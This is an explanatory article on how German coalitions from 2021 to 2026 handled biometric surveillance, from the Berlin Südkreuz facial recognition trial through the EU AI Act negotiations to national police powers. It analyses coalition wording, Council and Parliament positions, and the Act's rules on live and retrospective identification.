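# German coalitions on biometric surveillance and the prohibited practices of the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026

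## What the coalition promised in 2021

On 24 November 2021 Germany's Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and liberal Free Democrats (FDP) published their coalition agreement, *Mehr Fortschritt wagen*, which said that European law must rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans only some uses and leaves exceptions to the member states. In 2026 a later coalition of Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and SPD put live facial recognition into federal law.

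Biometric recognition means recognising people by bodily features that a computer can measure, such as the face, the voice or the way someone walks. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch distinguishes two uses in *Biometrische Überwachung* (2023). Verification is a one-to-one comparison, as when a phone unlocks if the face in front of it is similar enough to the one in its memory. The owner knows about this and usually wants it. Identification is a one-to-many comparison, in which software compares a face with a whole database, such as a police collection of photographs, to find out whose it is. The person may not know about it and, with cameras, can be many metres away, which is why the AI Act uses the term "remote" biometric identification.

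Police can run that comparison while the camera is recording (real-time identification), to find out whether a wanted person is there now, or later on stored footage (retrospective identification), to find out where that person has been. AlgorithmWatch stresses that in either case the software has to process the face of everybody who walks past in order to find one person. Most of the German dispute is about whether to treat this as a search for one suspect, as supporters do, or as a check on thousands of people whom nobody suspects of anything, as opponents do.

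The promise also concerned the EU's AI Act, which Germany could not make alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed it in April 2021 as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, must both adopt the same text, and they usually settle it with the Commission in closed talks known as the trilogue. The federal government represents Germany in the Council through its ministers and, in the preparatory rounds, through its ambassador and officials. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, has no vote there. Ministries run by different parties therefore have to agree on a German position first, and a coalition agreement is an obvious place to set it.

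### The test at Berlin Südkreuz

By 2021 German politicians had been arguing about facial recognition for years, largely because of a test at Berlin Südkreuz railway station. The Federal Police, the force responsible for railway stations, airports and borders, ran the test on live video from 1 August 2017 to 31 July 2018. Much of the detail is public because the government answered 26 questions from the Left party in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018).

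Three manufacturers supplied one system each, and the police connected them to cameras at an entrance, an escalator and an exit. Blue stickers marked the test areas. The police recruited 312 volunteers for the first phase and put their photographs into a database. An FDP inquiry, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Einsatz und Rechtsgrundlage von intelligenter Videoüberwachung*, puts the number at 275. The volunteers carried transponders that showed when they walked past, so the police could check whether the software had recognised them. *Imminent dystopia?* (Eireiner, 2020), a study of the press coverage, reports that each volunteer received a 25-euro Amazon voucher and that those who passed through most often could win prizes such as an Apple Watch.

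For six months the systems used good portrait photographs. For the next six the police used stills from the station's surveillance cameras to imitate the poor pictures they often have of a wanted person.

The hit rate is the share of volunteers walking past whom the software recognised, and the false alarm rate is the share of all people scanned whom it wrongly took for somebody in the database. An operator can usually raise the hit rate by accepting more false alarms. At Südkreuz, the police could combine the three systems in different ways. If an alarm from any one system counted, the combination recognised over 80 percent of the volunteers in the second phase, with false alarms for 0.34 percent of passers-by. If all three systems had to agree, there were almost no false alarms, but the hit rate dropped to about two thirds. These percentages come from the Federal Police's final report,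 as the Left quoted it. The interior ministry gave the public simpler figures, which the broadcaster DW reported as 80 percent hits and one false alarm per 1,000 people.

What such a rate means in practice depends on how many people walk past. The government put the station's traffic at 106,000 people a day. At the first phase's false alarm rate of 0.67 percent, a system that scanned all of them once would produce 106,000 × 0.0067, or about 710 false alarms a day. The test cameras covered only part of the station and scanned about 26,000 people a day, which gives 174. The same multiplication for the other rates:

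| Setting | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarms a day, 26,000 scanned | False alarms a day, 106,000 scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, systems combined | 76.7% | 0.67% | 174 | 710 |
| Second phase, any one system | over 80% | 0.34% | 88 | 360 |
| Second phase, all three agree | about two thirds | 0.00018% | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Ministry's public figure | 80% | 0.1% | 26 | 106 |

If ten wanted people were among the 26,000 (a generous guess for one station on one day), the first phase's rates would give the police about eight correct alarms and 174 wrong ones, so more than nineteen alarms in twenty would identify the wrong person. A ministry spokesperson told Fortune (2020) that the systems had "a minimal percentage of false positives". The percentage is small, but almost everyone who walks through a station is innocent, so it still produces many false alarms. A bigger database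 would produce more, because each face would have more chances to resemble someone in it.

The raw counts released by the government allow a rough check of these rates. On the days the police evaluated, the three systems produced 4,397 false alarms among some 930,000 people in the first half-year, or 0.47 percent, and 6,760 among some 2,010,000 in the second, or 0.34 percent. The second rate matches the final report, but the first is lower than the reported 0.67 percent, so the first row of the table may somewhat overstate the false alarm rate. That would still mean about 120 false alarms a day from the test cameras alone.

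The government argued that the software only raises an alarm and that an officer then compares the two pictures, so a mistaken match has no further consequences for the person. That is reasonable and may well be right, but the case for the technology rested on this one safeguard, which had not been tested. When the Left asked how well officers had compared the pictures during the test, the government replied that the test had not included that step.

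Other critics objected to the evaluation itself. The Chaos Computer Club (CCC), Germany's best-known hacker association, accused the police of deliberately embellishing the results. The headline hit rate was for all three systems combined, while single systems averaged 68.5 percent in the first phase. (Eireiner, citing the CCC, gives a range of 12 to 65.8 percent for single systems, which cannot describe the same measurement because the average would exceed the highest value.) In the second phase, the reference pictures came from cameras in the same station, which probably made the task easier than using pictures from an unrelated camera, though the government saw no effect on the result. The campaign group Endstation argued in *Zum Abschlussbericht Südkreuz* (2018) that the police had never run the test with an open mind. Before the final report appeared, Ulrich Schellenberg, president of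 the German Bar Association, had complained in FIfF-Kommunikation (2018) that the organisers were withholding technical details. Eireiner notes that the ministry had not defined success in advance.

Critics perhaps paid too little attention to whether the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned people. When the Left asked about this, the government answered that the volunteers were a "mirror image" of the station's travellers and that the police could not inspect the algorithms because they were trade secrets. It gave no error rates by group, so no one can tell from the published results whether the rates differed.

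The test also raised legal problems. When it began, Maja Smoltczyk, Berlin's data protection commissioner, warned of an enormous risk of abuse in *Biometrische Gesichtserkennung* (2017). The government based the trial on an existing clause about cameras in the Federal Police Act, which dates mostly from 1994, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026). It argued that the volunteers had consented and that nobody else was subjected to more than ordinary video surveillance. Endstation considered the test illegal. DW reported that Germany had no clear legal framework for permanent use.

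In October 2018, Horst Seehofer, the interior minister from the Bavarian CSU, announced that the facial recognition system had proved itself and that broad use was now possible. A month later, the government told the Left party that it had not yet decided. In January 2020, the ministry left facial recognition out of its bill for a new Federal Police Act. Eireiner reports that the ministry still called the results promising but decided to expand ordinary video surveillance first. She suspects that public criticism contributed to the decision.

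All three parties of the 2021 coalition had already dealt with the facial recognition test at Südkreuz. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Polizeiliche biometriegestützte Identifizierung von Personen* (2017), the Greens, then in opposition, described the planned test as the mass capture and analysis of faces in public. The FDP, also in opposition by 2018, questioned its legal basis. The SPD had governed alongside Seehofer, and DW reported that some SPD members were sceptical of his plans.

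### The wording of the agreement

The coalition agreement runs to more than 170 pages and covers biometric recognition in two short passages. The better-known one is on page 18, in a paragraph on key digital technologies, alongside microchips and research funding. There the SPD, Greens and FDP supported the AI Act and a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses. They also wanted to avoid "innovationshemmende ex-ante-Regulierung" (rules that companies must meet in advance and that hold back innovation). They promised that "Biometrische Erkennung im öffentlichen Raum" (biometric recognition in public spaces) and automated state scoring systems that use AI "sind europarechtlich auszuschließen" (are to be excluded under European law).

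A ban is among the strictest forms of ex-ante regulation, so the two sentences seem inconsistent. They are compatible if the parties wanted light rules for most AI and a ban on two uses of it.

In the chapter on domestic security (p. 109), the coalition agreement accepted video cameras at crime hotspots to supplement but not replace police officers. It rejected blanket video surveillance and "biometrische Erfassung zu Überwachungszwecken" (biometric capture for surveillance purposes). The state was to guarantee a right to anonymity in public spaces and on the internet.

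The scope of this promise is unclear, although it sounds sweeping. "Erkennung" is a loose term, which AlgorithmWatch uses for verification as well as identification. Read literally, the promise would therefore stop people from unlocking their phones in a park, which the coalition obviously did not intend. Readers have to infer the limits, and they could draw them in several places.

The promise does not specify whether it covers stored footage. The broader reading, which includes such footage, seems better because travellers are not anonymous if police can identify them a week later. One could argue, however, that police who run last week's station video through face-matching software do so in an office, so no recognition takes place "in public spaces". The Commission's proposal already distinguished "real-time" from "post" identification, and the parties could have settled the question by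 using either term.

The coalition agreement is similarly unclear about private operators. On page 18, the adjective "staatlich" (by the state) qualifies only the scoring systems, so the ban on biometric recognition seems to apply to anyone, including shops. Such a ban would matter for shops like the British supermarket AlgorithmWatch describes, whose system makes a biometric profile of every customer, lets staff mark people as suspicious and passes the profiles on to other shops nearby. But the passage on page 109 appears among rules for police and intelligence services, so a company lawyer could reasonably argue that the coalition meant to ban only state use.

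The coalition agreement is hardest to apply to the search for a single suspect. Police looking for one fugitive would say they were conducting a manhunt, not capturing faces "for surveillance purposes". Opponents would answer that the cameras still scan everybody. That phrase appears only on page 109, and page 18 sets no limit on purpose, so a coalition member could cite the agreement in support of either position.

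Finally, the word "europarechtlich" ("under European law") can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, the parties promised only to argue for a ban in Brussels and had no obligation at home if they lost. On a wider reading, a government that wants to outlaw a practice across Europe can hardly introduce it in its own stations. Page 109 supports the wider reading, because there the parties reject biometric capture without any reference to Europe. But on the same page they promised to revise the Federal Police Act without powers to use spyware on phones and computers, and they did not add facial recognition to that list. This omission supports the narrow reading, since it shows that the parties could exclude a particular power from a particular law when they wanted to. An EU ban also had a practical advantage, because it would bind the sixteen federal states, which have their own police laws.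 No court could have enforced the promise on either reading, since a coalition agreement is a political bargain between parties, in this case for the years 2021 to 2025.

### First reactions

Civil liberties groups were delighted but had reservations. In *New German government calls for European ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2021), the umbrella organisation European Digital Rights (EDRi) counted the passages among the strongest commitments in Europe so far. EDRi co-led Reclaim Your Face, a campaign of more than 65 groups for such a ban, and almost 30,000 Germans had signed its petition. Matthias Marx of the CCC welcomed the text but added that "words must be backed up by actions now and bound by law". EDRi also wanted the coalition to go further, above all by seeking a ban on social scoring by companies and on risk scores in welfare, policing and migration control.

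Biometric Update's *Incoming German gov backs EU ban on AI public facial recognition* quoted Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, who called the agreement great support for an EU-wide ban on "biometric mass surveillance". EDRi also used that phrase, but the coalition had not. Biometric Update's own summary used "remote biometric recognition" instead. The words "mass" and "remote" each add a limit that the German sentence lacks.

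The coalition's promise went further than the Commission's proposal, although Biometric Update presented the coalition as backing the Commission. The Commission had proposed banning only real-time remote identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions for finding victims and missing children, preventing terrorist attacks and other imminent threats to life, and tracking down suspects of serious crimes. The coalition's sentence on page 18 had no exceptions and was not limited to the police or to live video. A representative of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, took a similarly strict view at an industry workshop, arguing that even the Commission's limited exemptions "still imply mass surveillance". EDRi expected the governments in the Council to outline their first position within a week of the coalition deal, before the new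 German ministers had taken office.

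## Germany's position in the EU negotiations, 2022 to early 2024

The new government at first took the promise literally. On 16 March 2022 Christian Meyer-Seitz, a head of department in the justice ministry, told the Bundestag's Digital Committee that Germany would do without remote biometric identification, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022). The Commission's draft left it to each member state to authorise the exceptions in its own law, so Germany could decline to do so. In an answer to the Bundestag, the federal government called the coalition agreement decisive for its position on the AI Act and quoted the sentence from page 18 in full. The previous government had submitted no opinion on the draft, so there was no earlier position to reverse.

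By late summer the ministries had still not settled what the sentence meant in practice. In comments due on 2 September 2022, the German government (2022) reserved its view on biometric identification because "final discussions are still ongoing".

### The statement of 8 November 2022

On 8 November 2022 Germany told the other EU governments in writing that EU law should ban real-time biometric identification in public spaces but must not rule out retrospective identification, for example when police evaluate evidence. On the same day AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric Surveillance in Publicly Accessible Spaces* (2022), an open letter on behalf of 24 organisations, asked the German government to keep its promise. Germany's position became public only two months later, when Digitalcourage, a civil rights group from Bielefeld, published the document.

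The government had a practical reason for its position because German police were already searching stored images. *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence*, a news report from January 2023, gives the example of the investigations after New Year's Eve in Berlin, when police could compare pictures of unknown suspects with their databases. The state forces use a Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) collection of facial images of 3.6 million people. A European ban on retrospective identification might have ended such searches. It seems unlikely that all three parties had intended this in 2021.

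Germany was stricter than most member states on other uses of AI. Biometric Update's January article *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act, biometrics use*, which relays reporting by Euractiv, says that Berlin wanted to stop authorities from using AI lie detectors and emotion recognition (software that infers feelings from a face or a voice). It also wanted to ban AI that takes a judge's place in assessing whether someone will commit a crime. The article adds that Germany wanted EU law to exclude the automated scoring of debtors and of claims to social housing.

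Digitalcourage accused the government of breaking the coalition agreement. The coalition's own members of parliament also took positions that differed from the government's. On 18 January 2023, days after the document became public, the SPD-Fraktion's *KI-Verordnung* listed the parliamentary group's red lines, including "keine biometrische Erkennung im öffentlichen Raum" (no biometric recognition in public spaces). It did not distinguish between live and stored video. The FDP-Fraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023), a position paper from the same month, called for a ban on AI-based remote surveillance by the state. That wording is narrower, and a supporter of retrospective searches could probably accept it.

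In August 2023, the Left asked why the government had departed from the agreement. The government denied that it had (Bundesregierung 2023). It argued that the agreement rejects only biometric capture "for surveillance purposes" and that Germany had merely asked the EU not to exclude retrospective identification. Any German authority that wanted to use retrospective identification would still need a legal basis compatible with the constitution.

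Digitalcourage had the better case on the wording. The parties had wanted to rule out recognition under EU law ("europarechtlich auszuschließen"), but in 2023 their government wanted not to rule out one form of it under EU law ("nicht europarechtlich auszuschließen"). The government was right about the legal basis, since permission under EU law does not give a police force any powers, but the promise was about EU law. The government's defence relied on the passage on page 109 and left out the sentence on page 18, which it had elsewhere called decisive. It also did not argue that a search in a police office falls outside "public spaces".

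### The Council's common position

The member states' ambassadors agreed unanimously on a common text on 18 November 2022, ten days after the German comments, and the ministers adopted it on 6 December. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would have banned real-time identification only when police, or someone acting for them, used it for law enforcement. Police could still have used it to search for potential victims of any crime, to prevent terrorist attacks and specific threats to life, health or critical infrastructure, and to find suspects.

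The exception for suspects covered the 32 categories of offence for which the EU allows simplified extradition, if they carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. A member state could add any other offence with a maximum of at least five years. Ordinary theft carries up to five years in Germany, so a German government could have added shoplifting. The Council did not want to ban systems that identify people in stored footage. It classified them as "high-risk", which makes them legal if makers and users meet duties such as documentation and human oversight.

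Germany therefore voted for exceptions that its own comments had opposed. Its short declaration in the minutes, the Council of the European Union's *Statement by Germany* (2022), supported the text, noted "some need for improvements on certain aspects" and referred to the comments of 8 November, but did not mention biometrics. The comments were not yet public, so outsiders reading the declaration could not have known what Germany objected to.

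The Council's position angered civil society groups. AlgorithmWatch's *The Council's General Approach on the AI Act* (2022) criticised the wide exemptions for security authorities, and the group warned of "dangerous loopholes". Patrick Breyer, the Pirate Party MEP, argued that police always have thousands of suspects and victims to look for, so the exceptions could justify permanent face surveillance everywhere. His objection is strong because the Council's text required "temporal, geographic and personal limitations" without setting any.

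Germany would probably have changed little by saying no. Klaus Meyer-Cabri, another head of department in the justice ministry, later told the Digital Committee that there had been no majority in the Council for a strict ban, and that France was particularly worried about having to do without the technology at the Paris Olympics (Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung*, 2023). Germany's best hope after December 2022 was that the European Parliament would insist on a stricter text.

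### Parliament's ban and the government's answers

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It wanted to ban everyone, including private companies, from using real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces, without exceptions. It also wanted to ban the analysis of stored footage from such places, unless police were investigating a serious crime that had already happened and a judge had approved the search. Its position would also have banned emotion recognition by police and border authorities, at work and in education.

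Parliament thus wanted what the German coalition had promised on live identification. It was stricter than the German government on stored footage, but their positions were not that far apart, because Parliament would have let police search video of a murder or a terrorist attack.

The Left asked the government in written questions that August where it stood between the two texts, but received few clear answers. The government referred to the continuing negotiations when asked whether it supported letting each member state decide whether to allow real-time identification. It also did not say whether it wanted emotion recognition banned, replying that the ministries were still coordinating, although nine months earlier Germany had called for a ban on its use by authorities.

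The Left asked how to tell "real-time" from "post" identification, given that the Council's definition depended on whether capture, comparison and identification happened "near instantaneously". The government considered the definition clear enough and expected courts to resolve any remaining questions. It also confirmed that the rules on public spaces would not apply online, because the Council had defined a public space as a physical place.

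The Left also asked about human checks. At Südkreuz the government had relied on an officer to catch the software's mistakes. The Council's text required two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acted on it, but let member states exempt police and border authorities if they considered the requirement disproportionate. When asked whether it supported the exemption, the government replied only that it had approved the Council's text with a declaration. The final Act includes the exemption.

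### The trilogue of December 2023

The decisive talks ran from 6 to 8 December 2023. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency and so negotiated on its behalf; Germany was not present. Henning published the proposal the Council presented at the talks in *The Member States' Wish List*.

On stored footage, the governments wanted to keep the high-risk classification and add only a duty to notify the supervisory authorities, whereas Parliament insisted on a judge's approval. The governments also wanted to let authorities use biometric categorisation (software that groups people by their bodily features) to sort people by race, religion, political opinion or sexual orientation if the trait had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. A note in the draft gave religiously and politically motivated crimes as examples. Parliament wanted to ban this kind of sorting. The governments were willing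 to ban emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

Parliament gave up its complete ban on live identification, and with it the ban on live scanning by private companies. It also gave up the ban on emotion recognition by police and border authorities, a ban Germany had also wanted. In return, it got a shorter list of crimes and an authorisation requirement for many searches of stored footage. It also got a ban on inferring race, religion and similar traits from biometric data, without the Council's exception for crimes. Police may still label or filter biometric datasets that they have lawfully acquired. The negotiators also agreed to ban databases built by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or surveillance cameras.

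On 13 December the government reported to the Digital Committee, before it had seen a full text. Meyer-Cabri said Germany had always wanted to ban live identification and had wanted to allow retrospective use. In his view, the limits in the deal came very close to a ban without exceptions. Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary in the economy ministry, agreed that the result on biometrics was very near the German position.

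Members of the committee were less sure. Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP asked about loopholes for governments that care less about civil rights, since Germans travel to those countries too. Tobias Bacherle of the Greens found it worrying that such surveillance had been up for discussion at all. Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU was the sharpest critic. He called the deal the "worst of both worlds" because it burdened AI developers with bureaucracy while allowing remote identification, for which "an infrastructure" would now be created. His remark points to a weakness in Meyer-Cabri's assessment. A rarely used exception needs much the same cameras, software and database as a common one, and once a state has them, it can widen the exception by changing a law, within the limits set by the EU.

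### How the final rules work

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Recital 32, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 32* reproduces, gives the reasons: live identification can affect the private life of much of the population, create a feeling of constant surveillance and discourage people from joining demonstrations. Police may use it only where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

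- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- to locate or identify a person suspected of one of 16 listed kinds of crime, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

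The crimes include terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping and armed robbery, but also environmental crime (University of Luxembourg slides, 2024). The Council had proposed 19 crimes in December, and the negotiators dropped computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. Drug trafficking, which is not a rare offence, qualifies, but theft no longer does.

If police think a murder suspect will pass through a large station and want to search for him there, they first need a national law that allows the search, because the Act itself does not authorise it. They must have assessed the system's effect on fundamental rights and registered the system in an EU database. They then apply to a judge or an independent administrative authority, whose decision is binding. The judge or authority may approve the search only if objective evidence or clear indications show that it is necessary and proportionate,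 and must limit it to the time, place and persons strictly necessary. A request to search for this suspect at one station over one weekend might be approved, but an open-ended request covering all stations should be refused.

In an urgent case police may start at once, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours; the Council had asked for 48. If their request is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all data and results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the software's output. Police must notify the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI products, and the data protection authority of each use. These authorities report to the Commission every year.

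The cameras still scan everybody in the station, so the restriction to one target only limits whose name the police may learn.

Article 26(10) sets much lighter rules for searching stored footage. Police who search for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask a judge or an administrative authority for approval beforehand or within 48 hours. The administrative authority need not be independent, but a court must be able to review its decision. Every search must be linked to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a missing person. Police must record each use in the case file and report annually to the supervisory authorities. The article does not restrict searches to a list of serious crimes, so national law could allow one over a stolen bicycle.

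The approval requirement also has a large gap. Police do not need approval for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption probably applies when a camera films a robbery and officers compare the unknown robber's face with a police database, which must be one of the most common uses of the software. Police do need approval later, when they have a suspect and want to trace that person's movements through a week of station video. Meyer-Cabri, relying on what he had heard of the deal, had told the committee that a judge's approval for retrospective searches was an important safeguard against loopholes, but the exemption limits that safeguard.

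In the same sentence on page 18, the coalition had also promised to exclude automated state scoring as such, but the Act bans only some of it. Article 5(1)(c) covers AI that rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies to companies as well as the state, an extension that the Council had added and the coalition had not asked for. It bans a score only if the score leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A welfare office that scored applicants using its own records and treated them proportionately would not fall under the ban. The government had told the Left that, going by the negotiations, credit checks, the allocation of university places and job placement for young people were examples of scoring for specific purposes.

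| Use | Coalition agreement, 2021 | German statement, 2022 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live police scan | Ban | Ban | Ban with three broad exceptions | Ban | Ban with three narrower exceptions |
| Search of stored footage | Probably a ban, wording unclear | Must remain possible | Legal, high-risk | Ban, except for serious crimes with a judge's approval | Legal, high-risk; approval needed except to identify a suspect for the first time |
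| Scan by a private operator | Probably a ban | Unclear | Legal, high-risk | Ban | Legal under the Act, high-risk; data protection law may forbid it |
| Emotion recognition | Not mentioned | Ban for authorities | Legal, with a duty to inform people | Ban for police, at borders, at work and in education | Ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| State scoring | Ban | Ban on scoring debtors and claims to social housing | Ban if out of context or disproportionate | Much the same as the Council | Much the same as the Council |

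### The coalition's dispute over approval

In January 2024 the EU governments had to decide whether to accept the deal, and for some weeks it was unclear whether Germany would. German governments customarily abstain in the Council when their ministries disagree. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because approval requires the votes of states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have almost half of the EU's population, and with a fourth state they could have blocked the Act.

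The SPD and the Greens wanted to approve the deal, but Volker Wissing, the FDP minister for digital affairs and transport, opposed it. He worried about the burden on companies, and above all about the rules for general-purpose models, which are large AI models such as GPT-4 that developers can build into many different products. Biometric surveillance had little to do with his objection. Germany, France and Italy had jointly asked for lighter rules on general-purpose models before the trilogue. In December Wissing told the Digital Committee that Europe should not become the most heavily regulated market. His own party had helped to prepare the deal, because the economy and justice ministries had led the work on the Act and his FDP colleague Marco Buschmann ran the justice ministry.

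Svenja Hahn, an FDP member of the European Parliament, wanted stricter limits on police use of biometric identification, whereas Wissing wanted looser rules for developers. After drafts of the final text leaked, the online magazine of the retailer Galaxus named her among the critics of the biometric identification rules. Rejecting the Act would have served Wissing's aim better than hers, because without it the EU would have had no specific ban on live facial recognition.

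Industry did not fully support the minister either. On 26 January the KI Bundesverband (2024), an association of German AI companies, expressed surprise at the dispute. It disliked parts of the Act, especially the definition of AI, but warned that failing to adopt it could do more damage, because the European elections in June would bring months of uncertainty. Four days later Wissing announced that Germany would agree, and on 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text.

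## A national ban or new police powers: the German debate since 2024

Under Article 5(5) of the AI Act, each member state decides whether its police may use the exceptions for live identification. (Some papers from early 2024 cite this national opening clause as Article 5(4), its number before the final edit.) To use them, a state must pass a law that specifies which purposes and crimes are covered, how police apply for authorisation and who supervises them. It could allow searches for missing children but not for suspects, for example. Without such a law, its police may not use live identification for law enforcement. A state may also make stricter rules than the Act, both for live identification and, under Article 26(10), for stored footage.

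This clause allowed the coalition to pursue its promise through national law. The government had been able to say that there was no majority for a strict ban in the Council, but the SPD, Greens and FDP had a majority in the Bundestag.

A German ban on live identification would still have had little practical effect. The police already needed a new law before they could use live identification, and a later coalition that wanted it could pass one, as the CDU/CSU and SPD did for the Federal Police in 2026. A ban on retrospective identification would have changed much more, because the Act permits it and German police were already using it. But the government had asked the EU to keep retrospective identification legal. The Bundestag also could not have imposed a complete ban, because it legislates on criminal procedure but not on the states' police laws.

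### The calls for a ban

On 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament adopted the Act, 17 organisations published an open letter to the members of the Bundestag, *Menschenrechte schützen* (Humanistische Union, 2024). They wanted Germany to ban all remote biometric identification, live or retrospective. The signatories included the Chaos Computer Club and Amnesty International, but also the Catholic welfare organisation Caritas and a federation that supports football fans. They argued that the governing coalition had twice promised to prevent biometric surveillance, and that a national ban had to replace the European ban it had failed to secure. With later governments in mind, they also asked the "democratic forces" to limit the scope for abuse of power while they could.

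A week later the Left tabled a motion, *Anonymität erhalten* (Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues, 2024; paper 20/10747). It called on the government to draft a ban on remote biometric identification and emotion recognition in public spaces, and to seek an EU-wide moratorium on remote biometric identification. Even if adopted, the motion would only have asked the government for a bill. The moratorium was unlikely so soon after the EU had settled the question, but the national ban was a realistic demand. According to the motion, several SPD, Green and FDP members had already publicly called for national bans or restrictions that went beyond the Act.

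The Left's best argument was that police could film a demonstration, run the video through face-matching software shortly afterwards, and call the search retrospective to avoid the stricter rules on live identification. The party had already questioned the line between live and retrospective identification in 2023. The Act counts "limited short delays" as real time to prevent this kind of evasion, but it does not say how long a short delay is. The Left also shared the Austrian government's earlier objection that rules on police surveillance do not belong in a law about the market for AI products.

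Police in Saxony already had a facial recognition system, the Personal Identification System (PerIS). A parliamentary inquiry early in 2024 revealed that they were using it to track suspects in real time, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers call for bans on biometric surveillance*. In June, Saxony's data protection office said this could be unconstitutional and considered investigating the state's interior ministry. The AI Act did not yet prevent this use, because its bans only began to apply in February 2025.

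The "lawmakers" in that headline were two experts at a Bundestag hearing on the Federal Data Protection Act. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club said police had also secretly used the technology in Berlin, Brandenburg, Lower Saxony, North Rhine-Westphalia and Baden-Württemberg. He accused the BKA of giving a research institute facial images of about three million people, without a legal basis, to test recognition software. Simone Ruf of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights litigation group, wanted the Bundestag to add a ban to the data protection law, which it was already revising. That law applies to companies, federal authorities and, provisionally, state authorities, so a ban there could have reached further than one in police law. The coalition broke up in November without passing any ban.

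### The reversal after Solingen

On 23 August 2024 an Islamist attacker killed three people at a festival in Solingen. Within weeks the coalition introduced a "security package" that would have let police search the internet for faces and voices. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung*, a bill from the SPD, Green and FDP parliamentary groups, proposed this power for the BKA, the Federal Police and all criminal investigators. At the time, police could compare a wanted person's photograph only with their own databases. The bill would have let them also compare it with social media or Islamic State propaganda videos, to find the person or possible accomplices.

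The draft allowed the BKA to search only if specific facts supported a suspicion that someone had committed or would commit one of the listed crimes for which telephone tapping is also allowed. Other methods also had to be hopeless or much harder. A court had to approve each search. In an urgent case a head of department could order it, but the order lapsed unless the court confirmed it within three days. The draft excluded live images, such as those from a public webcam.

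The coalition could argue that none of this broke the promise in the 2021 coalition agreement, since a website is not a "public space" in the sense of the AI Act. But the agreement also guaranteed a right to anonymity on the internet, which seems hard to preserve if police can identify anyone in a holiday photograph.

The case of Daniela Klette provided a good practical argument for the power. Klette, a former member of the left-wing terrorist group Red Army Faction, had been in hiding for decades when a journalist found pictures of her online with face-search software. The Kassel legal scholar Schindler (2024), in *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung*, cited her case as evidence that police may need such searches. He also pointed out that the constitution gives great weight to fighting crime, and did not think the searches would violate human dignity, because they cannot produce a complete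 picture of someone's personality.

Schindler still concluded that the draft did not meet the constitution's requirements. Each search would cover large numbers of people who had given no cause for it and would not notice it. Some of the pictures would be online against the will of the people in them, perhaps illegally, and poor pictures would produce many false matches. The wording was also too vague to settle whether police could search with a photograph artificially aged by software, a computer-generated likeness based on a witness's description, or a picture showing only half a face. All of these would probably produce more hits, many of them wrong.

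The coalition then amended the draft to limit the searches to a narrower list of especially serious crimes, the list that applies when police secretly search a computer, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Inneres und Heimat* (2024). The amended text also required the government to regulate the technical details by ordinance and the BKA to inform the data protection authority after each search. It allowed the BKA to hire only contractors based in the EU or a Schengen-associated country.

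The package consisted of two bills, because only some of its provisions needed the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. The groups voted as follows in the interior committee on 16 October 2024:

| Group | Security and asylum bill (no consent needed) | Terrorism bill, with face matching for police (consent needed) |
|---|---|---|
| SPD, Greens, FDP | For | For |
| CDU/CSU | Against | Against |
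| AfD (far right) | Against | For |
| The Left, BSW (a party that split from the Left) | Against | Against |

Two days later the Bundestag passed both bills, and the Bundesrat refused its consent to the second. CDU/CSU can hardly have rejected the terrorism bill because of internet face matching as such, since their coalition agreement with the SPD provided for it a few months later. The power appeared again in a later bill of the same Bundestag, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der polizeilichen Befugnisse*, but that did not become law either.

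The asylum provisions became law because they were in the first bill. They allow the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees to compare an asylum seeker's photograph with pictures on the internet if the person has no valid passport and the office cannot establish their identity or nationality by less intrusive means. Staff must check every match by eye, and doubts about a match must not count against the asylum seeker. Asylum seekers were thus the first people against whom Germany expressly permitted internet face matching, and they did not have to be suspected of a crime.

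### Can police search the internet by face without a database?

Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases "through the untargeted scraping of ...". Scraping means automatically copying content from websites. The ban has no exception for the police, but it covers only faces, so it does not apply to a search by voice.

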